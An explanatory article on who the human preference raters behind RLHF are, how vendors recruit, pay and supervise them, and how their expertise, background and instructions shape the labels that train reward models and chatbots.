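# Who preference raters are, and how recruitment, pay and quality control affect their labels

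## What a preference label is meant to record

A preference rater is a person paid to compare, rank or score a language model's answers. Companies that develop chatbots train them on these judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sources also call raters labelers, annotators, evaluators, taskers or contractors. Each judgement produces a preference label, a record that the rater judged one answer better than another.

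Most raters find work through a contractor platform or a company that sells labels, rather than working directly for the developer. These intermediaries largely decide who gets hired, what a task pays, how long it may take and who checks it. Any of those decisions can change the labels, and therefore the chatbot trained on them.

### How a choice becomes training material

The rater sees a prompt, which is a user's question or request, and at least two candidate answers. The simplest task is to pick one. In an early OpenAI project, raters picked the best of four answers, to make better use of the time they spent reading the prompt (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The researchers had first asked for numerical scores, but found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ones. Raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT,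 ranked between four and nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

Preferences can also be inferred from scores. Raters for HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 12,000 pairs, scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) inferred a preference from the difference between the two scores in each pair.

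No developer could pay people to judge every answer a chatbot produces during training. Ziegler's team trained on two million generated answers, but had only 60,000 human labels for its summarising task. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula is the usual way to connect those numbers to choices:

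P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted probability that a rater will pick A is 1/1.22, or about 82%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 0.82. If the label says A, training pushes the two scores further apart with a strength proportional to the remaining 0.18. If the label says B, training reduces the gap with a strength proportional to 0.82, which is about four and a half times as strong. Labels that contradict the reward model's prediction therefore change it most, whether the rater had a good reason or pressed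 the wrong button.

The developer then trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same kind of label but trains the chatbot on the labels directly, without a separate reward model.

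### The intended judgement

Developers rarely say what a rater's choice is meant to represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities. Under "extension", raters answer as they think the designers would, in cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Under "evidence", their choices help establish facts, such as whether a statement is true or what the public finds offensive. Under "authority", raters decide how the model should behave because they represent the wider population.

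A developer that writes instructions and then grades raters against its own answers wants them to extend its own judgement. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. Every comparison then has an intended judgement, which is the choice a careful rater would make by applying the instructions as the developer meant them. If raters are instructed to judge, for example, what most people would find offensive, the intended judgement is an honest estimate of public opinion. Some developers leave more to the raters. Coyne cites work from 2022 in which Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Under that instruction, any sincere and attentive choice is the intended one.

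Even the people who wrote the instructions may not agree on how to apply them. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time on the four-answer task, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the raters supplied by the vendor Scale AI on 38% of the items about positive sentiment and 46% of the summaries. Raters can't be expected to match the researchers more often than the researchers match one another, so 60% is a fairer benchmark than 100%. The raters fell short of it by about 14 to 22 percentage points.

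### Three ways a label can depart from it

One prompt in MultiPref, another public dataset, is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer goes through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other is 53 words of advice that it depends on the person. Suppose the developer's instructions favour the shorter answer when both are sound, but the label records a win for the longer one.

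The rater may have understood the instructions and disagreed, thinking that anyone who asks such a question wants help working it out. Or the rater may have misunderstood "helpful" to mean "thorough", or clicked whichever answer was on the left without judging either. The label is the same in all three cases, but the developer would need to respond differently to each.

Disagreement is common in preference data. Zhang and colleagues found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, after excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. They concluded that factors such as length, technical level and vague prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases they examined, and outright errors in the answers played a part in 14%. But the researchers assigned these causes by analysing the examples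 themselves, so they could have mistaken a careless click on a long answer for a preference for long answers. Professional training does not remove honest disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes such disagreement among specialists assessing AI answers about mental health to different clinical philosophies, which averaging scores cannot reconcile.

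When raters honestly disagree, a developer can settle the question and write the answer into the instructions, or collect several labels per pair and preserve the disagreement. Dismissing the dissenting raters would only hide it. Preserving it takes more than storing the extra labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on every individual label, the models still scored one response clearly higher on pairs that had divided the raters.

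Misunderstanding often starts with the instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that such wording leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. InstructGPT's raters also had to guess the user's intent from the prompt alone.

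Sometimes the wording is clear but the rater still cannot judge the answer. A HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knows no number theory has little chance of noticing the mistake. Better guidelines, training and interface design can reduce errors of understanding, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, but judging this answer takes a rater who knows the subject. Taking a majority vote of more raters will not help if they all lack the same knowledge or misread the same sentence.

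The clearest signs that a rater made no real judgement come from people who rated the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset with scores out of 100, in which one person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these cases to the rater having no real preference. One person scored a "Hello" and the chatbot's routine greeting in return at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave both 47 and 1 to an answer that simply repeated the prompt, which suggests that at least once the person had not read it. The developer should drop the greeting item, because it gave even a diligent rater almost nothing to judge. The repeated prompt was an obvious failure, so the developer should discard the label and find out why the rater missed it. More training would do little for a rater who understood the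 task but was in a hurry.

Vote totals alone don't show whether raters disagreed or some of them clicked at random. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose answer A. The other 25 may sincerely prefer B. Or 50 raters may have read the answers and all preferred A, while the other 50 clicked at random and split evenly. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of about 1.1 in both cases.

To tell the cases apart, a developer needs something besides the label: a second rater's choice, the same item shown again to the same rater, a written reason, or a gold item (a task whose answer the developer has fixed in advance). Repeating an item won't expose a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater's choices will be consistent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to work out in advance how far a task depends on personal belief, since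 that determines whether disagreement is worth recording or needs fixing. Often, no disagreement is recorded. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public preference datasets have one annotator per item or a single merged label.

### From the developer to the rater

The developer buys the labels and writes the instructions, or at least decides what they should achieve. A vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor sells the labels or finds the raters. The raters receive their tasks on a platform, which may belong to the vendor. For example, Scale AI operates Outlier, according to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*. Another worker, called a reviewer, may then check what the raters submit.

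Developers describe their preference raters briefly. In the system card it released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it "partners with data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families from five companies. He found the format of the comparison tasks mostly well described, but little about how the companies select and train their annotators.

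The rater may know just as little about who receives the labels. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, England, who in December 2024 was about to start a PhD in literature and wanted extra income. He found Outlier through an online advertisement for work training language models.

The length of the chain matters most when raters misunderstand what the developer wants. InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. In the Glassdoor review *Not a scam, but still not great*, an Outlier worker complained of unclear instructions, unanswered questions and no way to ask reviewers to explain their feedback. One anonymous review is weak evidence about a whole platform, but a rater in that position learns that a submission was wrong without learning what the developer wanted. The rater may then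 repeat the mistake or start guessing at the reviewer's tastes.

### Other data work and other feedback

News reports about "AI trainers" often mix preference rating with jobs that produce other kinds of data. Some workers write model answers, also called demonstrations, for the chatbot to imitate. Others write rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. An AI judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into one score. Others label toxic text by sorting passages into categories such as sexual or violent, for example to train a filter.

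One person may do several of these jobs. Outlier tells applicants that they may write prompts, rank outputs or improve responses, and Ouyang and colleagues had their raters flag sexual and violent content as well as rank answers. A wage, an error rate or a complaint from one kind of work may not apply to another, so it matters which job a report describes.

Human ratings are only one of several sources of feedback. Chalkidis found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses, which the company can use to train later versions. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for Claude Opus 5 alongside synthetic data and feedback from users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that in mathematics and coding a program can often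 check an answer against a known solution, and rubrics extend automatic scoring to more open-ended tasks.

Cost is one reason for the shift. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents. They trained three small models on each kind of data at equal cost. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on synthetic data did at least as well as those trained on any of the human datasets. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarising.

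The price of human labels came from a 2022 crowdwork project. An AI judge decided which answers were better, and this may have favoured models trained on another AI's choices. The researchers checked the judge against two people on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Models trained on one widely used human dataset were substantially worse than those trained on another, and the gap remained after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter.

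## The companies and people who supply the ratings

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, recruiting them through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. These contractors were among the earliest preference raters and are the best documented. The researchers kept the team small so they could talk with the contractors often, and the contractors worked on the task full time. A screening test favoured people who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

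Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about their backgrounds. It found that 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree.

Those percentages may not describe the whole team, because only nineteen people, about half of it, answered the survey. 22% of that group is about four people, so one more Bangladeshi respondent would have raised that figure by around five points. The survey also counted each person once, although someone who ranked answers for months had far more influence on the reward model than someone who left after a week.

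Each contractor probably had a lot of influence. The reward model's training set contained 33,000 prompts, and to save money the researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison. If the contractors shared the work evenly, each ranked the answers to more than 800 prompts. A contractor who disliked long introductions, for example, could have marked them down hundreds of times without a second opinion.

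The researchers acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model. They described the contractors as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

### Where developers find raters now

Today, some companies that supply raters run the whole labelling job and deliver the results. Others mainly find suitable people, or provide a website where a developer can recruit them directly.

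Scale AI still supplies ratings through its platform Outlier. People apply directly to Outlier and wait for projects to appear in their accounts. An older Scale platform, Remotasks, drew heavily on workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Outlier puts more emphasis on degrees and specialist knowledge.

Surge AI finds workers through DataAnnotation, where they log in to a dashboard and choose from the available tasks. The platform sometimes drops people without telling them, and they find out when their dashboard is empty. They cannot tell whether the cause was poor work, a misread instruction or a shortage of projects. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, an investment research profile, describes Surge as more closely involved in running the work than Mercor. Developers tell Surge what kind of worker they want, and Surge tracks the workers' accuracy on gold items and their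 agreement with one another.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment business. According to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, its founders wanted to match software engineers in India with American companies that needed contractors. It now recruits people to produce training data, and Sacra reports that it makes its money from recruiting fees and from selling access to its network. It also supervises projects. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that workers must install time-tracking software, which the company uses partly to catch people who let a language model do the work.

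Mercor finds people through LinkedIn, outside recruitment firms and a $250 referral bonus for workers. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, came across it on LinkedIn in the summer of 2025. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes her interview with an AI agent, which asked detailed follow-up questions about a family she had helped. She started her first tasks two weeks later.

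Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. That figure is weaker evidence of quality than it may sound, because automated interviews cost Mercor little. The company therefore has no strong reason to discourage unsuitable applicants, and each one it rejects lowers the acceptance rate. Experienced AI workers with PhDs have complained on Reddit that they could see no pattern in who was accepted.

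Google obtains many of its raters through GlobalLogic, an engineering and outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Press reports in September 2025 described two groups working on Google's AI products, generalist raters and "super raters" hired for their knowledge of particular subjects. GlobalLogic assigns people to a customer's project and manages them there, so the arrangement is closer to ordinary outsourcing than to a website where anyone can pick up a task.

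Prolific started as a service for academic researchers who needed participants for surveys and experiments. Participants give details about themselves when they join, and researchers use those details to decide who may see a study. A developer that wants people of particular ages or nationalities can therefore ask for them. PRISM recruited its participants this way. A developer using Prolific has to write the task and decide how to check the answers, whereas a vendor such as Surge would help with both.

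Some developers employ their own raters. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, built a large in-house team of "AI tutors". In-house raters can get answers from the people who wrote the instructions more easily than contractors hired through other companies can, but the developer has to find its raters new work when a project ends.

### How many people do the work

Published headcounts are hard to compare because they count different things.

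| Supplier | What the figure counts | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | People with degrees available to the company | More than 700,000 | Company claim, 2026 |
| Surge AI | Expert contractors | About 50,000 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Mercor | Vetted experts in its network | About 300,000 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Mercor | Contractors hired during 2025 | Over 30,000 | Mint |
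| Mercor | People working in a typical week | About 30,000 | Company claim, 2026 |

The two lower figures for Mercor are similar, but a company can hire 30,000 people over a year and have far fewer of them working in any given week. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) also puts the number of people Mercor pays by the hour at around 30,000, without giving a time period. The figure of 300,000 includes many people who are waiting for work.

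Adding up the suppliers' totals would not give the size of the workforce either. People often join several platforms so that they have work when one has none, and each platform can count them. The totals also include people who write prompts, marking criteria or model answers but never compare two responses.

The same few developers buy from several of these companies. Mint lists OpenAI and Anthropic among Mercor's clients, and by July 2026 El Cronista's list also included Meta. Surge earned $1.2 billion in 2024 from about 12 AI developers, according to an outside estimate by Sacra. Even if those figures are only roughly right, they suggest that thousands of people could lose work if one customer left.

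Supervision has also changed since InstructGPT. Mercor had about 200 employees in the United States in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF. If 30,000 contractors were working then, there were about 150 for each American employee. Contractors supervise and review one another, so each employee didn't necessarily manage 150 people. But with so many contractors, most raters are unlikely to have the kind of contact with the developer that OpenAI's 40 contractors had.

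### From generalists to specialists

InstructGPT's contractors wrote stories, summarised text and answered everyday questions. When a task needed knowledge they didn't have, the researchers generally told them to skip it. This worked while most of the useful training came from ordinary requests. As chatbots improved, developers wanted the chatbots to handle the questions early raters had skipped, so they needed raters who could tell a good answer from one that only sounded good.

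OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs a question about laboratory methods for studying gene expression, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that by late 2025, Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. A 439-row list of occupations for an OpenAI project run by the job-search company Handshake included commercial pilots, music directors and soil scientists.

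xAI made the change abruptly. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 members of its annotation team, mostly generalists, and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

In June 2025, in the middle of this shift, Meta paid about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's other customers now had to consider what their orders might reveal to a competitor. For instance, a developer that suddenly asks for thousands of comparisons in chemistry has probably found that its model is weak in chemistry.

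After Meta invested in Scale, OpenAI said it was winding down its work with the company, and Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere. Scale laid off about 200 employees the following month. OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale and looking for more specialised data, so the deal probably sped up a change that had begun for other reasons.

Changing vendors can affect the labels, because the developer may get new raters who have to learn its instructions from scratch. If their choices differ from the old group's, the developer needs to find out whether the difference comes from the answers being rated or only from the change of raters.

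The group of raters rarely stays the same for long, even when the developer keeps the same vendor. A developer typically orders a batch of data, pauses the project while it tests the effect on its model, and then asks for something slightly different. The second batch may need only organic chemists, so the vendor drops everyone else. Some of the raters who understood the first instructions best may not be available for the next batch.

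Much of specialists' work isn't preference rating, so the move to specialists is easy to overstate. Kozak's team of about 40, for example, writes social-work tasks based on fictional cases, while a different team reviews the AI's responses. The recruitment of so many professionals shows that developers want expert data, but it doesn't show how many experts compare answers.

Companies also still recruit generalist raters. In November 2026, Mercor emailed the science writer John Horgan to invite him to join its "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade model output (Horgan 2026, *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*). But generalist roles are no longer open to everyone. In an advertisement for one such role, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor asks for a current or recent master's student, or a graduate of a "prestigious institution"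 with two or three years' experience. Applicants have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then take a paid assessment.

Raters on this project must own a Mac because the work requires one, but this excludes people who might judge the answers well. A developer that cares about its raters' backgrounds should consider how such practical requirements affect who can take part.

No recent survey like InstructGPT's covers this larger workforce, so most of what outsiders know about its members comes from journalists. Bianet describes professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Melania Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, spends about 10 hours a week on Mercor work on top of a job that takes 50 to 60 hours. Mint spoke to Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist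 laid off in 2024 after more than 20 years in the same job.

These accounts show the range of people involved, but not how common each kind is. Raters who agree to speak to a journalist may be unhappier with the work than most, or have more interesting stories. Others can't speak because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Project Lily

A recent OpenAI project, Project Lily, shows most clearly how ordinary conversations reach raters. Cox (2026) described it on 14 September 2026 in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, using leaked instructions, messages from the workers' Slack channels and real ChatGPT prompts. Hundreds of contractors work on the project, and they are recruited through a longer chain than InstructGPT's raters were. Mercor organises the work through a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок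 пользователей с ChatGPT*.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard hides the username but may show a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for. The contractor then writes what the user seems to be asking for, criticises several possible answers and scores each from one to seven, as IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* explains.

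The written summary encourages the contractor to read carefully and can help explain why ratings differ. Suppose two contractors give the same answer a two and a six. If their summaries describe different requests, at least one of them probably misunderstood the user. Otherwise, they more likely disagree about what makes a good answer.

Lily's contractors have information about the user's past conversations, while InstructGPT's raters had only the prompt. A contractor may know that a question about loan repayments comes from someone who has been asking about a small business. That should make the user's intention easier to work out, although a summary of old conversations could also mislead the contractor about a new one.

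OpenAI instructs contractors to look for answers that show an understanding of the user, help accurately and sound natural and "appropriately warm", and to mark down flattery, patronising language and too many emojis. ChatGPT may say that it found information, but it must not claim personal experience with phrases such as "as a chef, I like to". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy.

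So a polite, well-judged answer about a medicine could earn a high score of seven in Project Lily and still contain an error that only a pharmacist would notice. OpenAI would need another group of raters, or an automatic check, to catch it.

The score may not match what the user would have preferred, either. For example, a user might ask whether to send an angry email to a colleague. One answer praises the user's courage, and the other advises waiting until tomorrow. The user may enjoy the praise more, but a contractor following the instructions against flattery should probably score the second answer higher.

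One contractor told 404 Media that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. If so, two careful people could give the same answer different scores because they used different versions, or because they followed conflicting instructions in the same version. OpenAI would need a record of which version each contractor used before treating the difference as an error. The 404 Media report relies on a small number of workers, so it cannot show how often this happens.

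OpenAI can train on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user changes a setting, but by default it does not train on those from business and education accounts. Contractors are therefore likely to see more of what people ask at home than of what they ask at work. Anthropic told 404 Media that people also review conversations with Claude, but only if the user has turned on a setting that permits it.

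OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. Contractors are instructed to report tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After 404 Media published its article, OpenAI pointed to a statement on its website that people may review content to "improve model performance".

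*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so Project Lily is not especially large by the company's standards. Some contractors check others' work, including for signs that a language model did it, and vendors have dismissed people over such signs.

### What developers disclose

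Developers publish little about their raters, so outsiders learned about Project Lily from leaked documents. Chalkidis set out to answer ten questions in his review, one of which was about how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters, whether it considered their backgrounds and how many took part.

Chalkidis found that recent publications often leave out how companies collected human feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, among the oldest documents he examined, gives more detail about this than most newer ones do. He left the French company Mistral AI out of the survey because its documents did not meaningfully discuss the subject.

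His review ended in September 2025 and covered models up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The GPT-5 system card mentions data from "human trainers" without describing them. Anthropic's brief description in the Claude Opus 5 system card is more recent, but it does not name the data work platforms or give the number of workers or the countries where they live.

Developers have some good reasons to limit what they disclose. A detailed account of what they buy could help competitors, and publishing information about individual raters would be unfair to those raters. A company could still report how many raters it used and give broad figures for their countries and qualifications.

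Nobody outside the companies can say who supplied the preference labels for a particular current chatbot. The number of raters and how many labels each one gave are unknown, so a developer might rely on thousands of people equally or on a few dozen who gave most of the labels. Outsiders also can't tell which vendor supplied which labels, how often specialists judged answers in their own field, or how much human ratings counted compared with ratings from another AI.

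The raters often can't supply the missing information. Project managers may refer to the developer only as "the client", and workers who discover its name are usually not allowed to repeat it. According to The Insider, the Project Lily documents do not specify which OpenAI model the ratings are for.

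## How raters' expertise and background change the labels

A developer collecting preference labels first has to decide what kind of person to recruit. It might hire doctors to compare medical answers, take anyone who reads English well, or look for people who resemble its users. These groups sometimes prefer different answers, and whether one group's labels are wrong depends on what the developer wanted to know.

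### Specialists and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that directly show how experts' labels differ from crowdworkers' labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs of answers, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. A total of 227 people took part.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two specialists gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. To compare the groups without having to settle these disagreements, Jha used the 2,885 pairs on which the specialists agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

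Those pairs are probably easier than most, so 9.2% may be too low for the whole dataset. But some of the difference may be due to chance, because another two crowdworkers might sometimes have chosen the opposite winner from the first two. MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per pair, so we can't tell how often that would happen. Jha also compared two groups of raters on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots: the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited. These groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items, almost as often as MultiPref's specialists and crowdworkers did.

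A developer that buys one specialist label per pair should therefore expect a second specialist to disagree about half the time, so even specialist labels need a second opinion.

The choice of group made less difference to overall results. Specialists and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, because many of the differences between their labels cancelled out. Jha calculated that if ten models were spread over the same range, changing the group would have an 86% chance of changing the rank of at least one. The choice of group may affect reward models more, since they learn from individual labels, but Jha did not test this. Scattered differences should partly cancel out in a reward model too, but a consistent difference, such as one group always preferring longer answers, would not.

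Ordinary raters can come close to a specialist when the question is clear enough. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a specialist relabelled 120 items from a German dataset of hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. However, the raters were sorting content into categories, which are easier to define than what makes one answer better than another.

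### Errors that sound right

Non-experts have most trouble judging answers that are clear, confident and wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 96 people to judge answers to medical questions without telling them whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. Participants accepted as valid 95% of the AI answers that physicians had graded as accurate, 87% of those graded as less accurate, and only 81% of the answers written by doctors.

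The AI was GPT-3, which is now very old. Current chatbots would make fewer of those mistakes, but non-experts may find the remaining ones harder to notice.

On difficult questions, a wrong answer can be more convincing than a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong AI answers and 67.2% of right ones when the AI gave no explanation or sources. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so this result is not typical. But developers are most likely to need specialists for questions like these.

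In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three more recent chatbots (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 30 medical questions taken from Reddit. The physicians gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

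The physicians scored accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of understanding, so the results can't show how well the laypeople would have judged accuracy. The different criteria show why a developer should be careful with a single question such as "which answer is better?", since a physician and a patient could each answer it sensibly and choose differently.

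Laypeople also notice things that a specialist may overlook. Eight people who checked 23 ChatGPT explanations of medical reports struggled to find inaccuracies but pointed out jargon, confusing passages and generic advice (*Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024)).

Participants in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' when they didn't know the source. According to the paper, lawyers tend to hedge and warn against certainty. A rater who rewards decisive advice might therefore mark down a lawyer's answer for being properly cautious.

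Specialists have biases of their own. Shekar's team found that physicians rated AI answers and doctors' answers about equally when they didn't know the source, but physicians who could see the source rated the AI answers lower. Developers can avoid this bias by hiding where each answer came from.

The choice of raters also affects how good an AI judge appears to be. The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), laypeople agreed with an AI judge 80% of the time on dietetics and mental health, more often than specialists did. A developer that checks its AI judge only against ordinary raters could overestimate how well the judge handles specialist subjects.

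### Why specialists disagree

Physicians disagree even when given written criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. OpenAI's own measure showed less agreement, at 55% to 75%.

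The particular case or chance accounted for 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for 2.4%. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians could not explain the disagreements. Physicians disagreed no less often when they judged cases in their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, so they could have missed a real effect.

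Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was hardly any higher, at 13.4%, when medicine had no settled answer. A developer might reduce disagreement more cheaply by supplying a patient's age and symptoms than by finding more eminent doctors. The gain may be small, though, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation came from inconsistency and how much from firm differences of opinion.

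Training affects people's choices even in fiction, where there is no correct answer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Both groups compared short literary passages by human writers and chatbots without knowing which was which. The paper's odds ratios imply that the trained writers chose the chatbot's passage for quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

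The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored 0.41 for writing quality and the general readers scored 0.08. This suggests that the writers shared a standard, though not necessarily the right one for every developer, especially since the same group had written the human passages. No writer judged their own work.

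The gap between the groups also depended on the model that produced the writing. After the researchers trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating, both groups preferred the AI's passages (58% for trained writers and 70% for general readers). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar change, in which the gap between expert and lay preferences on quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. A developer that finds it doesn't need specialists to rate one model's answers should check again when the model changes.

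### Race, gender and country

DICES-350 is a dataset of safety ratings that Google researchers designed to show how people from different backgrounds judge the same material. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming to balance race and age, and removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each rated every conversation. Most datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups.

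*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so raters also disagreed within each group. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so gaps between groups are probably smaller in most other conversations.

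Homan's team also found that race and gender had combined effects, which were particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women. Their larger dataset had 252 raters, but some groups were still very small, such as the ten Indigenous raters.

Raters of the same race and gender can differ from one another as much as raters overall. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) measured the correlation between each DICES rater's labels and those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within the ten groups defined by race and gender. If race and gender explained most of the differences, the spread within groups would have been much smaller. These figures describe similarity to GPT-4, so they don't show how much of the variation in the safety ratings race and gender explain.

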